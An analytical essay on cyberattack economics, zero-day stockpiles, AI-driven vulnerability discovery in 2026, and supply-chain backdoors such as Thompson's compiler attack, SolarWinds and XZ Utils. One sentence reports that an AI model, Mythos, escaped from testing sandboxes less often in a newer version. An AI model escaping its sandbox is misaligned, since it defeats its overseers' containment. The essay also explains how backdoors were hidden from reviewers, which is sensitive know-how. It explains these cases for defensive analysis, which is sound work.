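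Most people with something valuable are also protected because attackers can't tell who they are. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking individually, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calculates that the attacker needs a visible feature 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Even after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. Herley also shows that as worthwhile victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably attack falls sharply.

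Herley (2010) argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that targeted attackers need value that is both visible and concentrated in a few targets. A company that publicly announces a leading AI model meets both conditions.

### What else an attack costs

An attacker who uses a zero-day risks losing it, because a defender who notices can report the flaw to the maker. If the flaw would be worth $5 million in later operations and this use has a 20 percent chance of exposing it, using it costs $1 million on average. That is a good reason not to use it to steal a shop's customer list, but it won't deter an attack on a target worth $1 billion.

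The victim or its government may also retaliate. The attacker has to multiply the penalty by the chance of being correctly blamed. If sanctions would cost the attacker $50 million and the chance of correct blame is 10 percent, the expected cost is $5 million. Attackers who hide their identity well can make this expected cost very small.

Finally, an attacker who spends time on one target has less time for others. Florêncio and Herley mention an attack on European bank cards in which researchers got a shop's terminal to accept a card without the right PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also took American cards, which didn't have that protection. This kind of safety depends on the attacker being willing to steal from someone else instead, and a spy who wants a particular laboratory's model weights has few substitutes.

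### States and ransomware

Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their model leaves out advanced persistent threats, which are patient, well-resourced intruders, many of whom work for states. It also leaves out attackers motivated by revenge or curiosity, and those who value the target's property at more than its price.

Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief who gets into a bank account needs accomplices to pass the money on before the bank notices, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. A spy who has copied a file needs to do nothing more. States still have to choose between targets because they have limited numbers of skilled staff, and something like the profit formula may describe how they choose. But *g* is then the value a government places on the secret, which the defender can't look up.

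Ransomware poses a different problem for the model, because it made ordinary targets more valuable to attackers. Herley thought that bank passwords were the best thing to steal from ordinary users, and that even those weren't very good. He mentioned ransomware as another possibility that worked best against people without proper backups, but he seems to have underestimated it. The thief doesn't need to find a buyer, because the victim pays to get the data back. A hospital's appointment records are worth almost nothing on the black market, but the hospital can't run without them. Many gangs also threaten to publish what they have taken, so backups don't fully protect victims.

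Average payouts had passed $2 million by 2025, according to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), and gangs preferred high-profile victims to large numbers of small ones. With a $2 million payout, a 1 percent chance of success justifies spending up to $20,000 on one victim. That pays for quite a lot of skilled work, so many ordinary companies and hospitals now have to worry about attackers who study them individually.

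### AI and the cost of tailoring an attack

Herley counted spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages written for a particular person, among the attacks that don't scale, because someone had to research each victim. Suppose that research takes half an hour and the criminal values the time at $20 an hour. If 5 percent of targets fall for the message and lose $100 each, each target brings in $5 on average but costs $10, so the criminal loses money however many people they contact. If an AI model does the same work for 15 cents, the criminal makes $4.85 per target on average and recovers a $20,000 set-up cost after about 4,100 targets.

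AI can now write a tailored phishing email for almost nothing, and fifteen cents is a realistic figure. The system in *SpearBot* (2024) produced such emails for 13 to 15 cents each, while *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Both calculations use the same price per token (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge), so the gap isn't due to AI becoming cheaper. SpearBot costs more because it drafts each email repeatedly and checks it with a detector, which uses many more tokens.

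*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that building the system still takes about 260 hours. AI phishing begins to pay better than an ordinary job at 2,859 targets under the paper's most favourable assumptions for the attacker, and at 54,123 under its least favourable. The lower number is about the size of a medium-sized company, so an attacker no longer needs millions of targets.

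AI may also raise the gain from each victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have had to choose between attacking many people crudely and a few carefully, and that language models will let them attack many people carefully. The researchers gave a model the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and asked it to describe everyone each employee wrote to. From this request alone, the model identified an affair between one man and a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Processing all the emails this way would cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee, and the researchers acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. But prices were falling fast. A small model found passwords in the same emails more accurately than the original GPT-4,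 at less than a hundredth of the price.

The same argument applies to rarely used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users. If AI cuts the fixed cost enough, those programs become worth attacking too. Language models' mistakes do little to hinder attacks on many targets. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10 percent of the revenue. Mistakes matter more against a single well-guarded target, where one clumsy attempt could expose the whole operation.

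All these costs come from researchers' experiments, and evidence from actual crime is less dramatic. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which draws on data from the criminal underground, finds that criminals have adopted AI in large, low-profit schemes, but that it has not widely disrupted the market for technical skill. Many criminals now use AI to write programs, but only those who were already skilled do so effectively. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that the available figures can't show whether phishing is becoming more targeted, partly because some count complaints and others count confirmed incidents.

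The profit formula suggests one reason for the gap. If cashing out was always the main expense, cheaper emails and malware won't change much. *Ransomware 3.0* describes a prototype that carries out an attack for about 70 cents' worth of AI use, but that figure doesn't cover collecting and laundering the ransom. Herley notes that if attacks cost nothing, the old model would apply to everyone and nobody could neglect any defence. Costs are still some way above zero, but people just below the point where a tailored attack becomes profitable have less protection than they had.

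In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues doubted that language models would help states much, because states already had the resources they needed. The Five Eyes' warning about models that hack into networks on their own suggests that this judgement is out of date. A state with plenty of money may still be short of expert hackers, and if AI can do part of their work, the state can attack organisations that its hackers previously had no time for.

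## Unknown vulnerabilities and automated discovery

A state needs expert hackers partly to find unreported flaws and turn them into working exploits. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, falling to between a tenth and a hundredth of that after thorough review. A program of a million lines would therefore still contain 30 to 2,000 bugs after such a review. Many of these would be harmless, but a single exploitable bug may be enough for an attacker.

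### How attackers get zero-days and lose them

People look for flaws by reading code or by running a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program junk data until it crashes. Someone then has to work out whether the crash is a security problem. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes how Google tests Chrome with a collection of fuzzers that can file reports automatically.

Turning a flaw into an exploit often takes little further work. For the exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied, the median time was 22 days. Nearly a third took a week or less, and the slowest took 955 days.

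Someone who finds an unknown vulnerability can report it to the software's maker, who may pay a reward, or sell it to somebody who wants to use it. Attackers almost always offer more than the maker. Schneier on Security's *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* mentions a hacker who got $250,000 from a US government contractor. By 2013, half a dozen small firms could together supply more than 100 exploits a year, according to NSS Labs' *The Known Unknowns* (2013).

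Dan Geer, a security researcher, thinks this trade has made zero-day attacks more common. In a speech reproduced in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014), he said that finding flaws was once a hobby, and that hobbyists announced a good find at once, before anyone else could claim the credit. As software improved, he said, the search became too hard to do in one's spare time, and people who do it for a living have no reason to share what they find.

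The US National Security Agency tells vendors about most of the flaws it finds but keeps secret some that it thinks "nobody but us" could find. Outsiders don't know how many it keeps. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier based a guess on Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear work. Stuxnet used four zero-days, and he reasoned that nobody would use four on one operation unless they had something like 100 or more.

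The owner of a zero-day can lose it even without using it. Another researcher may find and report the same flaw, or a programmer may remove it unknowingly while rewriting the code for another reason. Thieves can also take the exploit. The WannaCry worm of 2017 relied on an exploit stolen from the NSA and published by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Some flaws, however, which Ablon and Bogart call immortal, are never fixed because the maker has stopped updating the product.

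### How long a zero-day lasts

Ablon and Bogart's data came from a group of vulnerability researchers they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its exploits are probably similar to those a capable state has. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding another 20 to 30 that the group withheld as too sensitive. The public still didn't know about more than half of the flaws these exploits used.

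On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years from the discovery of the flaw until the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, types of exploit and the platforms affected, but found nothing that reliably predicted a long life. They had complete dates for only 127 exploits, which may have been too few to detect a pattern.

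They also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed a flaw that BUSBY already had. This happened to 5.76 percent of the stock in a typical year, 0.87 percent in a typical 90-day period, and 40 percent over the full 14 years.

A quarter of exploits are lost within 18 months, yet the stock loses only 6 percent a year, probably because of the exploits' ages. Exploits that are lost tend to be lost early, so a stock built up over many years consists largely of ones that have already survived that early period.

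Herr and colleagues found much more rediscovery. In a sample of 2,679 flaws from four open-source products, nearly all rated high or critical in severity, 12.7 percent had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for the Firefox browser, 21.9 percent for Android phones, and only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, an encryption library with just 57 flaws in the data. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report.

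The two studies counted different things. Skilled people had chosen the flaws in BUSBY's collection for use in operations, and Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public found one of those flaws. Herr and colleagues asked how often any two finders, whatever their skill, reported the same flaw, so their data includes many flaws that are easier to find. Private researchers may also search differently. A fuzzer tends to find different flaws than a person reading code does, so two groups can search the same program for years without often finding the same flaws.

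Both methods have weaknesses. Ablon and Bogart couldn't publish their data, so nobody else can check it. Herr and colleagues could count second reports of a vulnerability only until it was patched, because there is little reason to report it after that. This biases their rate downward. But researchers also follow each other's work and look where others have succeeded, so some of the finds weren't independent, which biases the rate upward.

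Neither study could measure how often two intelligence services are aware of the same flaw, which is what a defender most wants to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about Ablon and Bogart's figures, which record only flaws that became public, because a rival agency that finds a flaw doesn't announce it. For a leading intelligence service, the lower rate still seems the better guide, because BUSBY's exploits resemble its own. If it has 100 exploits, it can expect to lose about six in a year because other people discover the same flaws, and it can replace that many.

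### Are there few flaws or many?

Schneier asked in 2014 whether software flaws are sparse or dense, and much of the argument about zero-days depends on the answer. Fixing one flaw makes a real difference in a program that has six, because it may remove one that an attacker could use, but it makes no detectable difference in a program that has 6,000, because attackers and defenders will mostly find different flaws.

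Geer believed that flaws were sparse enough for the United States to buy them all. He proposed that the government offer ten times any competing bid and then publish everything it bought. The high prices would attract more people to look for flaws, and publication would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. A seller who refused to deal with Americans would know that somebody else might soon find the same flaw and sell it to them. Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* objects that flaws may not be so rare and that Russia and China would be unlikely to sell.

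Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. On this view, tools that remove the easy ones do a lot of good even if many flaws remain. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that people can clean up a particular program such as Chrome with enough work, but that the world contains an enormous amount of code and people keep writing more. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is the most pessimistic, arguing that any modern software in use always has more flaws left to find.

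Some of the best evidence that flaws are sparse came from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Ozment found that people were discovering flaws in it at a falling rate. The decline started later and was slower than he had first predicted, according to a note added to Ozment (2005), *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

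To estimate the number of flaws nobody has found, *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) borrows a method biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked frogs in the second batch should be about the same as the share in the whole pond.

Suppose one team of testers finds 40 flaws in a program and another team, working separately, finds 60. Six flaws are on both lists, so the second team found 15 percent of the first team's flaws. If its 60 flaws are also 15 percent of all the flaws in the program, the total is 400. Together the teams have found 94, so about 306 remain.

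The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are much easier, both teams will find those, the overlap will be large, and the estimate will be too low. If the teams use different techniques, the overlap will be small and the estimate may be too high. For the same reason, Ablon and Bogart's low rediscovery rate doesn't settle Schneier's question. They point out that it could mean that there are very many flaws, that the flaws are very hard to find, or both.

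### The chance that one flaw survives

A defender doesn't have to know the exact number of flaws to see how thorough the repairs need to be. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. The defender fixes *d* of them, and the attacker has working exploits for *a*. If the attacker's flaws are a random selection, each has a chance of *d*/*N* of being one that the defender has fixed. The chance that at least one exploit still works is then about:

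1 − (*d*/*N*)^*a*

If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has exploits for five of them, fixing 90 flaws leaves the attacker a 41 percent chance of getting in. The defender has to fix 99 to lower that chance to 5 percent. Against an attacker with 20 exploits, fixing 90 leaves an 88 percent chance, and even fixing 99 leaves about 18 percent.

If an attacker has a single exploit, fixing 90 percent of the flaws reduces the chance that it works to 10 percent. That is a good result for most organisations, but the same work is close to useless against an intelligence service with a large stockpile of exploits.

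The calculation assumes that the attacker and defender search independently. In practice, both find the easy flaws first, so the defender's repairs will disable more of the attacker's exploits than the formula predicts. An attacker who specialises in flaws that the defender's tools miss will do better than the formula predicts. An attacker with time can also wait until the defender has finished, see which exploits still work, and look for new ones among the remaining flaws. Success then depends on whether the attacker can find any remaining flaw, so repairing 99 flaws out of 100 may not help.

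New code also increases *N*. Suppose the defender has fixed 99 of 100 flaws and then releases an update that adds ten more. The fixed share falls from 99 percent to 90 percent, and an attacker with five exploits drawn from all 110 flaws again has a 41 percent chance that at least one works.

### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks. According to Anthropic's technical account, these included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the model could also write exploits for flaws it found.

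The oldest flaw it reported had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. This weakens the earlier evidence that flaws are sparse. The discovery rate in OpenBSD may have fallen because people were running out of flaws they knew how to find, while others remained that a searcher with different abilities could find.

By 2 November, Anthropic put the total at 37,966 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. The ledger listed only 7,349 of these findings. Of those, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. That left 5,276 real and distinct flaws, of which maintainers had publicly fixed 217.

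That is about 4 percent of the confirmed flaws and 0.6 percent of the number Anthropic claims. Much of the gap consists of candidates still waiting for review. In October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidates but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, because it didn't have enough people. Until the rest are checked, the true number of flaws could be well above 5,276 or well below 37,966.

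Maintainers' experiences differ a great deal. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, had the opposite experience. *Myths in R2Land* (2026), which he wrote as pancake, describes his receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in a single email. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem, and he found no false alarms. The program has over a million lines of code, and he had spent years testing it with fuzzers and other tools. Earlier in the year he had also fixed everything that an OpenAI programme had found. If that first AI search had found nearly all the flaws, Anthropic's should have found few, so flaws in radare2, at least, seem to have been fairly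 dense.

Firefox is a more encouraging case. Its April release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, which took more than 100 developers about two months, by pancake's account. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. He doesn't say in the quoted passage how many were serious, but it seems that even an organisation with good reason to expect capable attackers had many left to find.

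Other companies' models can do similar work, sometimes cheaply. AI Central's newsletter *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that a start-up called depthfirst spent about $1,000 on computing, or less than $50 per flaw, to find 21 flaws in FFmpeg, a popular video program that people had examined for two decades. In TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, the founder of the security company Intruder says that models anyone can use can also find and exploit new flaws with an expert's guidance. His company sells protection against such attacks, but its system did find a flaw in WordPress plugins that another researcher had found independently.

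The models are still improving. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws and less likely to escape from the sandboxes used in testing (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Both claims rest on the company's own tests.

### Do attackers or defenders gain?

Anthropic argues that defenders can come out ahead, because the models that find flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's developers. Developers have some advantages in this search because they have the source code, know how the program is supposed to work, and can check a new version before anyone else sees it.

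Suppose a software maker's new code adds 50 flaws each year, and the maker's yearly search finds half of all the flaws present. The number left after each search settles at 50. If a better tool finds 90 percent, the number settles at between five and six. It never reaches zero while new code keeps adding flaws, but a maker who runs the better tool before each release can stop most new flaws from reaching users.

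AI may also make stockpiles less durable. In October 2026 the PHP Foundation announced PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the language behind around 70 percent of websites. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody could make it work. According to AI Central, the security firm Calif found the flaws in August using an OpenAI model, and Google's security company Wiz found them days later using a Google model. Any agency that had been relying on those flaws would have lost them after more than a decade. If many searchers use similar models, such coincidences should become more common, and an exploit's average life could fall well below 6.9 years.

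But the repair of PHP2Shell went badly. Details of the attack leaked before a patch existed, and on the same day OpenAI announced that it had found critical flaws in PHP, which drew much more attention to them. Volunteers did much of the patching. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that the patch didn't cover older versions of PHP, and that attempted attacks eventually rose from thousands to millions, according to the head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites.

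As in the React case, a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that this makes publicly known flaws more dangerous than zero-days in some ways. Attackers with an AI model that can turn a patch into an exploit in hours can use that exploit for most of the 43 days that organisations typically take to patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out an exploit from small public clues, so open-source projects can no longer count on keeping a flaw secret while they prepare the fix.

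There is less evidence of actual harm. AI Central cites Google figures showing that attackers used eight zero-days a month in 2025 and eleven a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Some of that rise could come from better detection. Garrity, however, says that attackers have exploited almost none of the flaws that Glasswing has made public. This is reassuring about those flaws, but attackers may have found others with their own models and kept them secret.

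The outcome probably depends on who maintains the software. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could assign 100 developers to fixing the flaws and send the fixes to its users automatically. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and the project's policy is to fix and disclose known flaws within 24 hours, which is hardly possible with 372 at once. Nobody will repair the immortal flaws in abandoned products, even if an AI finds them. A defender who wants to benefit from AI therefore has to stop using software that nobody has time to fix.

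The backlog also creates a new target. Anthropic's ledger included 4,866 confirmed flaws that maintainers had been told about but had not publicly fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some quietly, but the reports on the rest are a larger collection of zero-days than the 207 exploits BUSBY gathered over 14 years. Many would be less useful, and most would still need an exploit. As with the React flaw, a spy could collect the reports by reading the maintainers' email.

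## Software, hardware and suppliers that must be trusted

The flaws in Anthropic's ledger were mistakes, which a maker can fix once it learns of them. But an attacker who reaches a product before the customer does can deliberately add a backdoor, and the maker can't fix a backdoor it doesn't know about. An update may even deliver the backdoor, as happened with SolarWinds' Orion software. From late March to early June 2020, customers who kept Orion up to date downloaded a backdoor from the company's own update service, while those who had stopped updating in February avoided it.

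### A backdoor that isn't in the source code

Reading a program's source code, the text that programmers write, can miss a backdoor because computers don't run source code. A compiler, itself a program, first translates it into an executable, a file of machine instructions that few people can read. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed, in three steps, how to hide a backdoor in this translation.

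He began with the student puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program is possible, and it can also contain and print any amount of extra text.

Next, he explained how a compiler can contain something that its source code doesn't. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to compile each new version. Suppose they want it to accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. They first write "\v is 11" in the compiler's source and compile it. The executable now contains the number, so they can change the line to "\v is \v" and compile again. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each new executable gets it from the one before.

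Finally, Thompson replaced the harmless number with an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added code that accepted either the user's password or one that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source and add both changes to the resulting program, using the trick from the puzzle. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source.

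After that, the source code of the login program and the compiler is clean, but compiling either one puts the backdoor back. A clean compiler and an infected one have the same source code, so no one can tell them apart by reading it. Recompiling everything doesn't help if the only available compiler is infected.

Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they didn't entirely write themselves. He got the idea for a compiler that inserts backdoors from Karger and Schell, who described one in a 1974 US Air Force study of an earlier operating system. He also tried his compiler on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), the group never noticed. According to online notes titled *Trusting Trust*, somebody did, because the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes cite forum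 posts, so it is hard to know which account is right.

Viruses have also spread through compilers outside the laboratory. jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, mentions one from 2009 that affected Delphi, a programming tool.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for this attack. The defender needs the suspect compiler *A*, the source code *s* that supposedly produced it, and an unrelated compiler *T* for the same language.

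The defender first compiles *s* with *A*, which should produce an exact copy of *A*. An infected compiler passes this check too, but if *A* can't reproduce itself, the rest of the test won't work.

Then the defender compiles *s* with *T*. The result should do the same job as *A*, but its bytes will be different because *T* translates in its own way. The defender uses this new compiler to compile *s* once more. If *A* is honest, it and the new compiler are two translations of the same program, so they should produce identical output from identical input. Writing *c*(*s*, *X*) for the result of compiling *s* with *X*, the test is whether:

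*c*(*s*, *c*(*s*, *T*)) = *A*

If *A* contains a backdoor that isn't in *s*, the two files will differ. *A* never ran during either compilation, so it could not have inserted anything. Comparing two files byte by byte is easy, whereas working out whether two different executables behave the same way is extremely hard.

*T* can be slow and even contain backdoors, provided that none of them affects this source code in the same way as the one in *A*. Wheeler recommends a compiler written by different programmers, preferably one older than *A*, on its original discs because an attacker could have altered a copy on the internet.

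The compiler must also give the same output every time for the same input. Some compilers put the time of compilation in the output file, and Wheeler cites a Java compiler whose output depended on where in memory it had stored its data.

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, which may contain a backdoor. Wheeler describes an attacker who adds a self-reproducing backdoor to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from the source of version 3. If the developers use version 2 to compile version 3, the backdoor survives in the new executable, and a reviewer who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 won't find it. The defender therefore has to repeat the test for every release or read every change.

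*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Wheeler's dissertation, formally proves that the test works if its assumptions hold. He also applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. This weakens Thompson's conclusion considerably, because a defender can check a compiler without having written it. But the defender still has to trust that nobody has corrupted *A* and *T* in matching ways, and that the computer running the test reports the result correctly.

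### SolarWinds

Large organisations use Orion, software made by the Texas company SolarWinds, to monitor and manage their networks, so it has access to much of what is on them. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, intruders were inside SolarWinds perhaps as early as January 2019. The government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The intruders rehearsed in October 2019, when SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers an update containing their test code, Krebs on Security (2021) reports. By February 2020 they had placed a program called Sunspot on the server that compiled Orion. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the program checked every second whether a compilation of Orion had started. If so, it checked that one source file was the version the attackers expected, because a failed compilation would have made the developers investigate. It then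 replaced that file with a version containing the backdoor and put the original back when the compilation finished.

Developers who read the stored source code would therefore have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the software after compiling it, so the file with the backdoor carried a valid digital signature (Microsoft, 2020). Customers received it through the normal update service. The backdoor then did nothing for about two weeks, so a few days of testing on a spare machine would not have revealed any malicious activity.

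According to GAO, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the backdoor, but that the attackers broke into fewer than 100. A US official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. By leaving more than 99 percent of the possible victims alone, the attackers avoided much of the attention a mass attack usually attracts.

They also broke into FireEye, a security company, which led to their discovery. In late November 2020 FireEye investigated an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye told Congress that such alerts are common when new phones come out, and its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, called this one a "severity-zero alert" in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. But the employee, when asked, said he hadn't registered the phone. More than 100 FireEye staff worked on the investigation, which led to the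 company's Orion server. They examined 4,000 executables before they found the backdoor, according to The Record.

Staff at the US Justice Department had earlier suspected their own Orion server and pointed SolarWinds to a specific file, according to a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a vulnerability in their code and found none, and the exchange ended after some weeks. If they were reading the stored source, they would have found nothing because it did not contain the malicious code. SC Media reports that two earlier customer support inquiries also turned out to be related to the attack.

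FireEye's staff deserve credit for following up a trivial alert, and few companies could have done the search that followed. But the discovery depended on the attackers choosing a victim full of professional investigators and then setting off an alert. According to The Washington Times (2021), Senator Mark Warner said that nobody else had detected the attack, not even the government with its multibillion-dollar cyber defences.

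### XZ Utils

The SolarWinds attackers had to break into the company whose software they altered, whereas the person behind the XZ attack became one of XZ's maintainers.

XZ Utils is a free compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). One volunteer had maintained it since 2009. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the attack on it from the project's records. Someone using the name Jia Tan offered a first small change in October 2021. In May and June 2022, other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. By December, Jia Tan was publishing releases and owned the project's new GitHub page. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, and only eight changes were malicious, all of them in 2024.

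Jia Tan put the backdoor in two compressed files that looked like test data. A compression library needs damaged and odd files for testing, so nobody would expect to be able to read them. The script that unpacked the files and added the backdoor was only in the archive that Jia Tan prepared for each release, not in the repository where other programmers read the code. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Jia Tan left it out of the repository to avoid detection. Release archives often differ slightly from the repository, so a difference wasn't suspicious in itself.

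The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but several versions of Linux modify it to work with systemd, a component that does. Once loaded this way, the backdoor replaced a function that checks login keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, soon reported errors in it. Jia Tan publicly discussed "fixes" and, two weeks after the 5.6.0 release, released version 5.6.1 with an adjusted backdoor.

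Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft who said he wasn't a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processor time. He measured failed logins at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published the explanation on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), about two years and five months after Jia Tan's first contribution.

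By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Red Hat's next release for businesses was about a month away. Luck played a larger part in this discovery than in the SolarWinds case. The delay came mainly from a slow search through memory, and Freund might not have noticed anything if Jia Tan had written that search better. The attack had already got past the project's main maintainer, the distributors who packaged the new version, and the malware scanners.

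AI may make such a discovery less dependent on luck. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised the differences between the library's executables before and after the attack, and correctly marked the new version as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged it harmless when using its own summaries, but malicious when using GPT-5's. This is encouraging, but the attack was already famous, and GPT-5 may have learned about it in training. A single case also isn't enough to estimate how often the method would raise a false alarm.

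### Hardware and the people who handle it

Tampering is harder to find in hardware than in software, because software is easy to copy, compare and recompile, and a buyer can't do any of this with a chip.

The US National Security Agency has intercepted parcels, as the breaker did in the server game. An internal document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff opening shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the parcels on. Counterfeit equipment also gets into ordinary supply chains. In 2018 alone, American officials seized 213 shipments of network equipment with counterfeit trademarks, according to GAO. A counterfeit router isn't necessarily a spying device, but these shipments show that buyers can't rely on the label. X-rays and comparison with a known genuine board can reveal an extra part, but not a change to the software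 stored in a genuine part.

There is much less evidence that anyone has added spying hardware at the factory. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had put tiny chips on Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and Pixel Envy's *Inside the SolarWinds Breach* notes that the story remains uncorroborated. The report may be partly true, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

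An attacker could also hide a circuit inside a chip, where it would be far harder to find than an extra part on a board. In the 2016 paper *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues built such a circuit, which can require as little as one added gate, the basic unit of a digital circuit. It contains a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a certain wire switches and loses it again between switches. Normal programs don't switch the wire often enough to fill the capacitor. The attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor is full, and the circuit then changes a stored bit, which gives the program control of the processor. The researchers had a working chip made with this circuit, and none of their varied test programs triggered it.

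Even a simpler hidden circuit can be impractical to find by testing. If it responds to one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Examining a chip layer by layer under a microscope might reveal the circuit, but this destroys the chip. If an attacker has altered 10 of a company's 10,000 chips and the company takes apart 100 at random, it has about a 90 percent chance of missing all ten. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a factory adding such a circuit for an attacker, but this isn't very reassuring when the tests are so weak.

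Attacks on firmware are better documented. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described a group of spies whose tools could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen brands. Wiping the drive and reinstalling everything left the altered firmware in place. An owner can request a copy of a drive's firmware, but the altered firmware handles the request and can return a clean copy. Reading the memory chip directly avoids this, though the owner then needs a genuine copy for comparison. Thompson warned in 1984 that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels of the machine.

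A company that rents computers from a cloud operator can't inspect anything physically. It can encrypt data that it stores or sends, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, and the operator could read it then because it controls the machine. No major cloud company is publicly known to have secretly copied a customer's running programs. But most evidence of this would be in the operator's own records, and a government can order an operator to hand over data without telling the customer. The operator's staff are also a risk, and the customer has no say in how the operator vets them.

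### What each remedy leaves to trust

Developers can extend Wheeler's comparison to ordinary programs by making their builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. This would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because a clean computer compiling the stored source would have produced a different file from the one SolarWinds shipped. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison without the source code, but Wheeler suggests a trusted organisation could check such software privately and publish only the fingerprints of the files.

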